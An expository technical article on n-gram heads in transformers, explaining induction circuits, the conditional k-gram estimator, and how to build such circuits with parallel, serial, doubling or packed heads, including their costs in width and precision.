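# N-gram heads: how transformers match several preceding tokens and count what followed them

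## Attention heads and the counts they must compute

An n-gram head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It compares the last few tokens of a prompt with every earlier stretch of the prompt and predicts the next token from what followed each match. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for heads that appeared in transformers trained on strings from random artificial languages. N-gram heads extend the older idea of an induction head, which matches a single token. Matching two or three tokens takes more machinery inside the network and leaves fewer matches to count.

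A token is a unit of text from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of a word, or in synthetic experiments one of a small set of symbols. A language model takes a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the tokens that did come next. The weights stay fixed after training, but predictions still tend to improve as a prompt gets longer because the prompt itself carries information.

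Researchers call this in-context learning, though some use the term to mean that a model picks up a task from a few worked examples. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) measured something broader: how much lower the model's error is at the 500th token of a prompt than at the 50th. Counting what followed what earlier in the prompt is in-context learning in that broader sense.

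### The residual stream and attention

A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the prompt. The vector starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, where an early layer writes to one part of the vector and a later layer reads from it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector at the final position into one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function usually turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

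Attention heads move information between positions. Each head multiplies the stream vector at position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$ scores how well position $j$ fits what position $i$ needs, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{\ell \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_\ell)}$$

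The sum stops at $i$ because a next-token predictor must not use later tokens. The head then computes the weighted average $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, passes it through one more linear map and adds the result to the stream at $i$. A head "attends to" position $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. It can separately learn where to take information from, through its queries and keys, and what information to take, through its values.

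When several positions tie for the highest score and all the others score far lower, softmax splits nearly all the weight equally among the tied positions. The head's output is then approximately the average of their values. If the values encode tokens, this average gives each token's relative frequency among those positions, so attention can count, or at least compute proportions, without an explicit counter.

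Many models add to each score a learned number that depends only on the distance $i - j$, which lets a head attend to a fixed offset regardless of the tokens. Most transformers also follow each attention layer with a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which transforms each position's vector separately, but much of the theory on induction heads omits the MLPs.

### The two-step induction circuit

Take this prompt of fourteen tokens, from a vocabulary of four:

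`a b c a b d c b a a b c a b`

The last token is `b`. It occurred four times before, at positions 2, 5, 8 and 11, and the tokens that followed were `c`, `d`, `a` and `c`. A predictor that matches only the last token should therefore give `c` a probability of 1/2, and `d` and `a` 1/4 each.

A head in the first layer cannot do this. From position 14, it would have to attend to position 3 because of the token at position 2, but the first-layer key at position 3 encodes only that position and the token there. One-layer models learn cruder rules, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram makes C more likely when the current token is B and A occurred somewhere earlier.

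Two layers solve this problem. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into a free part of the stream. Position 3 then holds both its own token, `c`, and the preceding token, `b`. In the second layer, the induction head builds its query from the current token and its keys from the copied previous tokens. At position 14 the query encodes `b`, so it matches the keys at positions 3, 6, 9 and 12. The values there encode `c`, `d`, `a` and `c`, and their average is the answer above. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, because the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's output.

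"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" worked out the induction mechanism from the weights of a small attention-only model, then tested the model on random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, which is hard to explain by stored knowledge, since ordinary text doesn't teach a model what follows a random token. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back. The paper, which introduced induction heads, also mentions in an aside that other two-layer models had a head that attended a bit further back, presumably so that some induction heads could match more than one token.

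Olsson and colleagues turned the random-repetition test into a definition. An induction head is one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated, and raises that token's probability. They also checked the explanation for why one layer fails. They changed the architecture so that each key became a learned blend of the key at its own position and the key one position earlier, which hands the network the missing ingredient for free. One-layer models with this change gained the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. (Their larger hypothesis, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in big models, rests on correlational evidence at that scale. The account of n-gram heads doesn't need it.)

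The two heads can also be connected in ways other than K-composition. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes their positions to the later head, which attends to the token after each copy.

Induction heads also differ in which earlier occurrences they use. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) describes the original induction head as retrieving the token after the most recent occurrence. In the example, this head would predict `c` with certainty. The paper uses the term "statistical induction head" for a circuit that uses all the occurrences to produce a probability for each possible next token. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) also defines the induction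 head's output as an average over all the occurrences, and the definition of n-gram heads keeps this averaging.

### When one matched token is too little

In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before it is first followed by "Potter". Olsson and colleagues tracked how well a model predicted this "Potter" token over training. The prediction got worse while induction heads were forming, because the model began to predict "Dursley" again.

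Matching a second token would not help here. "Mrs Potter" and the second "Mrs Dursley" both open a sentence, so the full stop before "Mrs" matches too. With a third token, the contexts no longer match, but then there is no earlier occurrence to copy from.

In the fourteen-token prompt the second token does help. The prompt ends in `a b`, and one of the four earlier `b`s came after `c` instead:

| Position attended to | Token there | Two tokens before it | Weight when matching `b` | Weight when matching `a b` |
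|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `c` | `a b` | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 6 | `d` | `a b` | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 9 | `a` | `c b` | 1/4 | 0 |
| 12 | `c` | `a b` | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Matching two tokens gives `c` 2/3, `d` 1/3 and `a` 0. The one-token answer combined what follows `a b`, with a weight of three quarters, and what follows `c b`, which in this prompt is always `a`, with a weight of one quarter. If the token before `b` actually affects what comes next, the combined answer is wrong, and a longer prompt will not correct it.

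Induction heads in trained models seem to use some of this extra information. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described replacing the attention of induction heads in two-layer models with an idealised rule. A rule that attended to exact one-token matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65% of the performance lost by removing the head. Adding two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter of the loss unexplained by either kind of exact match.

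### The conditional k-gram estimator

The general rule matches the last $k$ tokens, and $k$ is the order of the match. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, call it the conditional k-gram model. For a candidate next token $s$, it is

$$\hat p_k(s \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{\#\{i : x_i = s,\; x_{i-1} = x_n,\; \dots,\; x_{i-k} = x_{n-k+1}\}}{\#\{i : x_{i-1} = x_n,\; \dots,\; x_{i-k} = x_{n-k+1}\}}$$

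where $i$ runs from $k+1$ to $n$. The denominator counts the positions whose $k$ preceding tokens equal the last $k$ tokens of the prompt, in the same order. The numerator counts how many of those positions hold $s$. The final occurrence does not count itself, because nothing has followed it yet.

Raising $k$ further in the example leaves fewer earlier matches to count. The last three tokens, `c a b`, occurred once before, at positions 3 to 5, and `d` came next. So the order-3 estimate gives `d` a probability of 1, although the order-2 estimate was highest for `c`. Orders 4 and 5 have the same single match and give the same estimate. At order 6 there is no earlier match, so the formula gives zero divided by zero.

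A vocabulary of $S$ tokens has $S^k$ possible contexts of length $k$. For pairs, that is 16 contexts with the toy vocabulary and about 2.5 billion with a real vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) stress that exact matches for long contexts are too rare for reliable prediction, and that plain counting gives zero probability to any continuation that has not yet appeared in the prompt. Smoothing, the classical remedy, adjusts the counts so that unseen continuations get some probability.

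A real head must also attend somewhere when nothing matches, because its attention weights always sum to one. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special start token in that case and contributed nothing.

Rajaraman and colleagues define a k-th-order induction head as one whose attention from the last position is highest at exactly those positions whose $k$ preceding tokens match the last $k$. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) treats such a head as equivalent to the conditional k-gram estimator, but this holds only in the limit as the gap between the scores of matching and other positions grows. Suppose an order-2 head gives matching positions a score of 2 and all others a score of 0. In the running example, the three matches then get about 67% of the weight, and the other eleven positions share the rest. With a score of 5, the matches get almost 98%. Both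 heads satisfy the definition, but only the one with the larger gap comes close to the estimator. The head must also copy the tokens it attends to, which the definition doesn't require. Earlier layers must provide the keys for an order-2 head by bringing two preceding tokens to each position instead of one, most simply with a separate first-layer head for each of the two.

### Markov chains of order k

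To test whether a network computes this estimator, it helps to have data for which the right $k$ is known. A Markov chain of order $k$ is a random sequence in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the last $k$ tokens:

$$P(X_{n+1} \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(X_{n+1} \mid X_{n-k+1}, \dots, X_n)$$

A table can represent the chain, with one row for each of the $S^k$ contexts and the probabilities of the next token in each row. An order-2 chain over four tokens has 16 rows. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) uses "n-gram language model" and "higher-order Markov chain" as names for the same object.

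The conditional k-gram estimates the row of the table for the current context. On data from an order-2 chain, an order-1 estimator generally converges to the wrong probabilities because it averages rows that differ. An order-3 estimator converges to the right ones, but with a four-token vocabulary it divides the same data among 64 contexts instead of 16. The best order therefore depends on both the source and the prompt length.

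### Counts in the prompt and counts in the weights

N-gram statistics can also come from the training data, in which case the network stores them in its weights. The simplest case is a transformer with no layers, which maps the current token straight to a prediction. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best reproduce the two-token statistics of its training text, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An induction head doesn't store these statistics and instead uses the prompt, so if a prompt pairs "Barack" with some other surname, the head will promote that surname.

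Stored statistics can also cover sequences longer than pairs. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* cites work by Nguyen (2024), who compared language models' predictions with rules built from n-gram frequencies and found that models learn simple patterns before more complex ones during training.

On ordinary text the two sources mix, and several groups have built tasks to separate them. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences drawn from one fixed Markov chain, except that the token after certain trigger tokens followed a rule specific to each sequence. Predicting well requires both the stored pairs and the pairs in the prompt. The model learned the stored pairs quickly, and the induction head developed more slowly.

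How stored knowledge combines with the induction head's output depends on the model. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) analyses a construction in which a feed-forward layer adds the logarithm of each token's stored probability to that token's score. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so stored knowledge can only lower scores, most of all for unlikely tokens, and any increase must come from the induction head.

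Edelman and colleagues drew a new random Markov chain for every training sequence. The weights can then learn how to count, and something about which chains are typical, but they cannot store the transition table of the current chain. This makes fresh chains the cleanest data for studying n-gram heads, but results on them do not show how much a model trained on text relies on the same counting.

### Names that clash

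The number in "n-gram" often causes confusion because only some researchers include the predicted token in it. An order-2 match uses counts of three-token sequences to measure how often each token followed a given pair.

| Tokens matched ($k$) | Sequences to count | Edelman and colleagues, Nichani and colleagues | Rajaraman and colleagues | Akyürek and colleagues, hard-wired heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
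| 1 | pairs | 2-gram (bigram) | conditional 1-gram | NGH¹ |
| 2 | triples | 3-gram (trigram) | conditional 2-gram | NGH² |
| 3 | runs of four | 4-gram | conditional 3-gram | NGH³ |

Akyürek and colleagues use both conventions in one paper. Their baseline "2-gram model" conditions on one token, while their head with a "2-gram" match conditions on two. Stating the order $k$ avoids this ambiguity. An ordinary induction head has order 1, and "n-gram head", "higher-order induction head" and "long-prefix induction head" all refer to heads of order 2 or more.

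"Head" is ambiguous too. Edelman and colleagues use "induction head" for a whole circuit, whereas Olsson and colleagues use it only for the later of the circuit's two heads. The term "n-gram head" has the same ambiguity. In the eight-layer model that Akyürek and colleagues examined, the head that attends to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the last two tokens is in layer 5, but it appears to depend on previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3, which together bring two tokens of history to each position. It is clearer to call only the layer 5 head the n-gram head, and all three together the n-gram circuit.

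## Build the circuit with one head per preceding token

The simplest n-gram circuit uses one attention head for each preceding token. For order $k$, the first layer has $k$ fixed-offset heads, which copy the tokens 1, 2, …, $k$ positions back. The second layer has a single head, the n-gram head, which compares the end of the prompt with the copied tokens at every position. Nichani et al. and Rajaraman et al. both published versions of this circuit in 2024. The weights below follow D'Angelo et al., who write out every matrix.

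Their model is a "disentangled" transformer. It has no MLPs, and each head appends its output to the stream as new coordinates instead of adding it to the existing ones. Nichani and colleagues proved that any attention-only transformer can be written in this form with the same number of layers and heads, and vice versa, so the only drawback is a wider stream. Each token enters as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The model matches tokens using the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ.

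### Layer 1: copy by position

Head $h$ ignores what the tokens are. Its score from position $i$ to position $j$ depends only on the distance:

$$e^{(h)}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } i-j = h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a large $\delta$, softmax puts nearly all the weight on position $i-h$, and the head copies the token there. After all $k$ heads have run, position $i$ holds $k+1$ separate blocks, numbered from 0:

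$$h_i = (x_i,\; x_{i-1},\; \dots,\; x_{i-k})$$

The fourteen-token prompt from the previous section is `a b c a b d c b a a b c a b`. With $k=2$, position 6 now holds `d`, `b`, `a`, and position 14 holds `b`, `a`, `c`.

These heads need some encoding of position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single head without one cannot attend reliably to the previous token. If a token is repeated, both copies have the same key, so the head must weight them equally. The proof does not rule out that earlier heads could supply the missing information. D'Angelo and colleagues encode position with one learned number per distance. A common alternative is rotary encoding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between them. *Round and Round We Go!* also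 proves that a head with RoPE can attend to the previous token.

### Layer 2: compare shifted windows

The n-gram head scores each position $j$ by multiplying the stream vectors at the last position $n$ and at $j$ through one matrix. For $k=2$ the matrix is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta_1 I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \beta_2 I \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix of vocabulary size. Rows correspond to blocks of the query and columns to blocks of the key. The entry $\beta_1 I$ compares the query's current token with the token just before $j$, and $\beta_2 I$ compares the query's previous token with the token two before $j$. For general $k$ the score is

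$$e_{nj} = h_n^\top W h_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, \mathbf{1}[x_{n-r+1} = x_{j-r}]$$

Each agreement at offset $r$ therefore adds $\beta_r$. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, leaving out the first $k$ positions because they lack a full set of predecessors:

$$A_{nj} = \frac{\exp(e_{nj})}{\sum_{\ell=k+1}^{n} \exp(e_{n\ell})}$$

Block 0 of the key, the token at $j$ itself, has no part in the match. It is what the head copies. The head averages the whole stream vectors using these weights, and the readout matrix keeps only block 0 of the average:

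$$\hat p(s) = \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} A_{nj}\, \mathbf{1}[x_j = s]$$

As the $\beta$s grow, this approaches the conditional k-gram estimator whenever the prompt contains an exact match.

Two details can cause errors when coding this circuit. First, D'Angelo and colleagues number the blocks from 0 but print the matrix entries as $S_{r,r+1} = \beta_r$, which only works if rows and columns start at 1. In a language with zero-based arrays, copying the formula literally leaves the most recent token out of the match. Second, the readout already gives probabilities, so the final softmax of an ordinary model would flatten 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0 to roughly 0.36, 0.26, 0.19 and 0.19. Rajaraman and colleagues avoid this by using a ReLU as the output function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged.

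### The example, with numbers

The prompt ends in `a b`. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \beta$, the positions score as follows:

| Position | Token there | One back, two back | Score | Attention at $\beta=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | `c` | `b`, `a` | $2\beta$ | 33.2% |
| 6 | `d` | `b`, `a` | $2\beta$ | 33.2% |
| 12 | `c` | `b`, `a` | $2\beta$ | 33.2% |
| 9 | `a` | `b`, `c` | $\beta$ | 0.22% |
| 11 | `b` | `a`, `a` | $\beta$ | 0.22% |
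| 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 13, 14 | various | no agreement | 0 | 0.0015% each |

The three exact matches get about 99.5% of the attention. The prediction is 66.4% for `c`, 33.2% for `d` and 0.2% each for `a` and `b`, compared with exact proportions of 2/3, 1/3, 0 and 0.

Position 10 has the same two predecessors as the exact matches but in the opposite order. It scores zero because separate blocks preserve order. Position 11 matches the query only on the older token. A classical n-gram model that fell back from pairs to single tokens would count position 9 but not position 11. This head gives the two positions equal weight unless $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ differ.

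### Why the match must shift by one

The blocks are easy to misalign. If the $\beta$s sit on the diagonal of $W$, the head compares the query's current token with the token at $j$, and the query's previous token with the one before $j$. The best matches are then positions 5, 11 and 14, where the pair `a b` ends. All three hold `b`, so the head predicts `b` with near certainty.

On every prompt, an unshifted head finds places where the last $k$ tokens occurred and copies the final token of each occurrence, which is the prompt's own last token. A model that keeps repeating its last token probably has this bug. The token that followed each occurrence is one position later, so the head must find positions whose *preceding* $k$ tokens match the prompt's last $k$.

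The shift can go in different places. Rajaraman and colleagues put it in the key matrix, which starts reading one block further along than the query matrix. Nichani and colleagues put it in the first layer. At every position but the last, their heads copy the preceding tokens as above. At the last position, each head attends one place nearer, so that together they copy the last $k$ tokens including the current one. The second layer can then use a block-diagonal matrix to compare what each head copied at the last position with what the same head copied at earlier positions.

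In that version, the last position also matches itself perfectly and adds one false count for its own token, which Nichani and colleagues include in their formula. In the example, `c` drops from 2/3 to 1/2, `d` drops from 1/3 to 1/4, and `b` rises from 0 to 1/4. With $m$ true matches, the false one gets a share of $1/(m+1)$, which is small in long prompts over a small vocabulary but would be large for rare contexts. The circuit also predicts correctly only at the final position, because no other position holds its own last $k$ tokens in the right blocks.

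### What it costs in width

In an ordinary transformer, whose stream has a fixed width, the builder has to reserve the blocks in advance. Theorem 4.4 of Rajaraman and colleagues gives a width of

$$d = (k+2)S + k + 1$$

for a vocabulary of $S$ tokens. One block of size $S$ holds the current token, $k$ blocks hold its predecessors, and one receives the answer. Of the remaining $k+1$ coordinates, $k$ mark the offsets and one holds a constant for the queries to read. The running example needs 19 dimensions. The disentangled version ends up with $2(k+1)S$, or 24, because its second layer appends an average of every block and the readout discards all but one.

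Nichani and colleagues also store each position as a one-hot vector, so their matrices grow with the prompt. *What One Cannot, Two Can* gives their parameter count as $(k+(k+1)^2)(S+T)^2 + T(S+T)$ for a prompt of length $T$. For the running example, that is 3,816 parameters, all but a few dozen of which are zero.

With $k=2$ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the theorem requires a stream of 200,003 dimensions, far wider than language models use. A model trained on text has to store tokens as dense vectors that overlap a little, so the one-hot construction shows what such a circuit computes but can't literally describe its weights. Precision is less of an obstacle, since Rajaraman and colleagues state that on the order of $\log T$ bits keep the error to the order of $1/T$. The circuit can also use fewer heads if it has more layers or more precise weights.

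### The serial alternative

A stack of previous-token heads, one per layer, can also produce these blocks, with each head attending at most one position back. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, use this arrangement to prove that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model. Their construction stores fixed probabilities in the weights instead of counting n-grams in the prompt, but a circuit that does count can collect the preceding tokens in exactly the same way.

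In the example, position 5 receives `a` from position 4 in layer 1, and position 6 receives `b` from position 5. In layer 2, position 6 attends to position 5 again, but this time copies the block that layer 1 filled there, which holds `a`. Position 6 now has `d`, `b`, `a`, the same tokens two parallel heads would have given it. After $k$ such layers, every position has its $k$ predecessors, and the n-gram head goes in layer $k+1$. The eight-layer model in the previous section, with previous-token heads in layers 2 and 3, seems to use this arrangement.

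Each layer should move only the newest block. The value matrix in Svete and Cotterell's proof does this, but their informal equation adds the previous position's entire shifted stream. The difference is harmless for $k=2$. For $k=3$, adding the whole stream would multiply the four blocks by 1, 3, 3 and 1. A match on the middle token would then count three times as much as a match on either of the others, unless the $\beta$s were adjusted to correct for it.

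Imprecise attention weakens the signal more when heads run in series than when they run in parallel. If each previous-token head puts 90% of its attention on the right position, a token that passes through three of them keeps about 73% of its strength, while a parallel head with the same precision would keep 90%. Svete and Cotterell avoid this problem by assuming hard attention, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring position. Their position vectors would work poorly with softmax because, near position 100, the right position's score exceeds its neighbour's by only about one ten-millionth before scaling.

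They also prove that $k$ parallel heads in one layer can do the same job, and conclude that inspecting individual components is not a canonical way to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model. So a model without an offset-2 head may still match more than one preceding token.

### Faults and their signs

Gradient descent finds much the same weights. When Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models with $k$ heads on sequences where each token depended on the previous two or three, each first-layer head learned to attend to one offset. D'Angelo and colleagues found copying heads at offsets 1 and 2 in an ordinary two-layer transformer, and the shifted block pattern in a disentangled transformer they trained. Trained circuits are less clean than hand-built ones, though. Hand-built circuits also go wrong when the constants are too small.

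**Blurred offsets.** A first-layer head's attention to its target weakens at later positions because there are more other positions to attend to. With the scores above, the head at position $i$ gives its target a share $e^\delta/(e^\delta + i - 1)$ of its attention. At $\delta = 5$, that share is 92% at position 14 but only 13% at position 1,000. Reaching 99% at position 1,000 would take a $\delta$ of about 11.5.

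RoPE can be much worse. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) builds a head with score $C\cos(i-j-h)$ and proves that the target's share is at least

$$1 - N e^{-C\Delta_N}, \qquad \Delta_N = \min_{1 \le u \le N} (1 - \cos u)$$

for prompts of up to $N$ tokens, with $u$ a whole number. Up to 14 tokens, the closest competitor is six positions from the target, $\Delta_N$ is 0.04, and $C = 182$ guarantees 99%. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. Once the prompt reaches 44 tokens, $\Delta_N$ falls to 0.00016 and the same guarantee takes a $C$ above 53,000. The construction uses only the fastest of RoPE's rotations, and a head that combined several could tell those two positions apart more easily. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (2026) defines a "certified range" for such heads: the longest prompt over which the target still beats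 every other position by a sufficient margin after rounding.

Trained heads also put some attention on the wrong positions. Nichani and colleagues trained one-head models on twenty random patterns of dependence in 20-token sequences, and the first layer put 84% of its attention on the correct position on average.

Unequal scores for exact matches are a sign that the copying heads' attention is blurred. Suppose each copying head in the running example puts 80% of its weight on its target and 20% on the position before that. Position 12 then scores $1.6\beta$ and position 6 scores $1.48\beta$, because the token three back now affects the comparison. At $\beta=5$, position 12 gets 1.8 times the attention of position 6. Raising $\beta$ to 20 makes it 11 times, so sharpening the second layer makes the attention more unequal.

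**Overlapping blocks.** When there is too little room for separate blocks, the head can't distinguish the order of the tokens. In the extreme case, the n-gram head's queries and keys have room for only one block, so the head adds the two tokens' vectors together. The query becomes `a` + `b`, and the reversed pair before position 10 scores as high as a correct match. The `a a` before position 11 does too, since two copies of `a` give the same dot product as one `a` and one `b`. With a large $\beta$, the prediction becomes 2/5 for `c` and 1/5 for each of the other tokens. One can test for this by swapping the two tokens before an earlier match and checking whether the head still attends there.

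**Attention scale too low.** When $\beta$ is too low, the score gap from the previous section is too small. Tokens that never followed the context, such as `a` and `b` in the example, then get noticeable probability, while the exact matches still get equal attention. Raising $\beta$ fixes this problem but not blur, so it can be used to tell the two apart. Longer prompts need a larger $\beta$. For example, if one position in 1,000 matches exactly and all the others miss by one token, $\beta = 5$ gives the exact match only 13% of the attention. A low $\beta$ isn't always a mistake, because attention to partial matches also works as smoothing.

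The first positions have too few preceding tokens to fill the window. At position 1 the copying heads can attend only to position 1, so every block there holds the first token. If a prompt starts with `a` and ends in `a a`, position 1 looks like an exact match and adds a false count for `a`. At position 2 the offset-2 head has no target, so it averages the first two tokens. Nichani and colleagues accept such errors because they are a vanishing fraction of a long sequence, but in a short prompt one false match can outweigh the real ones.

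D'Angelo and colleagues block these positions with a large negative score at their distances from the end of the prompt. This works only for a query at the last position of a full-length prompt. In a fourteen-token prompt, the mask starts at a distance of twelve, so a query at position 10 can still attend to positions 1 and 2, which are nine and eight places back. Their training loss covers only the final prediction, so this gap doesn't affect their results. For a model that predicts at every position, Svete and Cotterell's padding works better. In the notation used here, it puts $k$ start tokens before the text. Every real token then has $k$ predecessors, and a block that contains a start token cannot match a block of real tokens.

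## Build it with fewer heads: the trade between depth, width and precision

The circuit in the previous section needs $k$ heads in its first layer because each head fetches one token. One head per layer is enough if the model has more layers, or if the head packs several tokens into one vector. Packing keeps the model shallow but requires numerical precision that grows with $k$.

### Doubling the window

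A previous-token head gives each position a window of two tokens, its own and the one before. If the head in the next layer attends two positions back and copies everything stored there, the window grows to four tokens. A head in the third layer that attends four positions back extends it to eight. After $\ell$ layers with one head each, every position holds $2^\ell$ tokens.

In the running example, `a b c a b d c b a a b c a b`, position 14 holds `b`, `a` after the first layer, and position 12 holds `c`, `b`. In the second layer, position 14 copies both tokens from position 12, which gives it `b`, `a`, `c`, `b`, enough for an order-3 match. The serial stack from the previous section moves one token per layer, so it would need three layers to collect the same tokens. For $k=7$, doubling needs three layers and the serial stack needs seven. Doubling also loses less to imprecise attention, because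 the token seven positions back moves in three hops, of 1, 2 and 4 positions, instead of seven. If each head puts 90% of its attention on the right position, the token keeps 73% of its strength with doubling, compared with 48% in the serial stack.

Rajaraman and colleagues have each head split its attention equally between its target and the current position. The head therefore outputs the sum of two windows, and a later matrix subtracts the one already in the residual stream. If the head attended only to its target, the subtraction would be unnecessary.

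They give the number of layers as $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil$, and the version published at NeurIPS 2024 repeats it. This is the number of layers that collect the tokens. It leaves out the n-gram head, which can only compare what earlier layers have already written. The full count is

$$L = \lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil + 1$$

| Order $k$ | Printed count | Count with the matching layer |
|---|---|---|
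| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2–3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4–7 | 3 | 4 |
| 8–15 | 4 | 5 |

For $k=1$ the printed formula gives a one-layer induction head, but Theorem 4.1 of the same paper uses two layers. The proof correctly shows by induction that layer $\ell$ produces windows of $2^\ell$ tokens, but its last step wrongly treats the windows from layer $\lceil \log_2(k+1) \rceil - 1$ as holding $k+1$ tokens, when they hold at most $k$. The printed formula also contradicts the paper's lower bound, discussed below, which rules out three layers at $k=6$.

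A model can combine extra heads with extra layers. A layer with $H$ heads can multiply the window by $H+1$, so two heads at offsets 1 and 2, followed by two in the next layer at offsets 3 and 6, collect nine tokens. That is enough for order 8, with a third layer to do the matching.

Doubling saves no width, because every token still has its own block in the stream. The proof also rounds $k+1$ up to a power of two, so the running example at $k=2$ takes 23 dimensions, compared with 19 for the parallel circuit.

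### Packing the window into one vector

A fixed-window head can instead add the tokens together with different weights, so that the sum still shows which token was where. Let $e_x$ be the one-hot vector of token $x$, and define

$$u_n = \sum_{r=0}^{k-1} 3^r e_{x_{n-r}}, \qquad v_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} 3^{r-1} e_{x_{j-r}}$$

The vector $u_n$ packs the last $k$ tokens of the prompt, and $v_j$ packs the $k$ tokens before position $j$. In both, the oldest token has the largest weight. Each coordinate is a sum of distinct powers of 3, which identifies the places where that token occurred. Position $j$ is therefore an exact match when $v_j = u_n$. (Attention weights sum to one, so the head really outputs these vectors divided by $(3^k-1)/2$, but the division makes no difference to the match.)

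Rajaraman and colleagues use powers of 2 in their proof sketch and powers of 3 in the full proof. Both give every window its own vector, but powers of 3 leave a wider gap between the oldest token's weight and the total weight of the others.

To get these weights from softmax, the head needs a score of $r \log 3$ plus a large constant inside the window, and 0 outside it. The printed proof multiplies $r \log 3$ by the large constant instead of adding it, which would put nearly all the attention on the oldest token. The proof in *What One Cannot, Two Can* adds the constant.

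### Why the vectors need normalising

Packed vectors have a problem that separate blocks do not. The running example ends in `a b`, so $u_n$ has a 3 for `a` and a 1 for `b`. Four of the contexts that occur earlier in the prompt compare with it as follows:

| Context before $j$ | Coordinates for `a`, `b`, `c` | Plain dot product with $u_n$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a b` | 3, 1, 0 | 10 | 1 |
| `a a` | 4, 0, 0 | 12 | 0.949 |
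| `b a` | 1, 3, 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| `c b` | 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

With the plain dot product, `a a` scores higher than the exact match because repeating a token makes the vector longer. Dividing every vector by its length removes this advantage. The dot product is then the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which reaches 1 only when they point in the same direction. Since the coordinates of every full window's vector add up to the same total, two full windows whose vectors point in the same direction are equal.

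Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can do the division. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If the stream stores each vector together with its negative, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length. Rajaraman and colleagues place this step after the feed-forward layer, which first picks out the packed window so that the rest of the stream doesn't affect its length. They state that the result also holds for the usual arrangement.

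Three layers with one head each are then enough for any $k$. The first layer packs $u$ at every position, the second packs $v$, and the third is the n-gram head, which compares $u$ at the end of the prompt with $v$ everywhere else. The n-gram head needs both because its query must include the current token and its key must exclude it. The second layer also writes a number that is larger at positions with a full window, so that the n-gram head doesn't attend to the first $k$ positions. The paper prints this number as $3^{k+1}/5$, but its formula gives $3(3^k+1)/4$, or 7.5 for $k=2$. The head only requires the number to be larger for full windows than for partial ones.

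The stream has $6S+3$ dimensions regardless of $k$. With four tokens that is 27, fewer than the parallel circuit needs when $k \ge 4$.

### The cost in precision

The n-gram head multiplies the cosine by a scale $\kappa$ before softmax. To give `a b` 100 times the attention of `a a`, it needs

$$\kappa = \frac{\ln 100}{1 - 0.949} \approx 90$$

In the parallel circuit, where a near miss scores $\beta$ lower than an exact match, the same ratio requires a $\beta$ of 4.6. With $\beta=5$, that circuit put 99.5% of its attention on the three exact matches. A packed head with $\kappa=5$ puts only 74% there and 19% on position 11, which is preceded by `a a`.

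The required scale grows quickly with $k$. Take a context of $k-1$ `a`s followed by one `b`, and compare it with a context of `a`s alone:

| Order $k$ | Cosine of the near miss | Scale for a 100-to-1 ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.949 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.9965 | 1,330 |
| 4 | 0.99967 | 14,000 |
| 8 | 0.99999995 | 99 million |

Each extra token cuts the newest token's share of the vector to about a third. The gap in the cosine depends on the square of that share, so the scale must grow about ninefold for each extra token. The parallel circuit still needs a scale of only 4.6.

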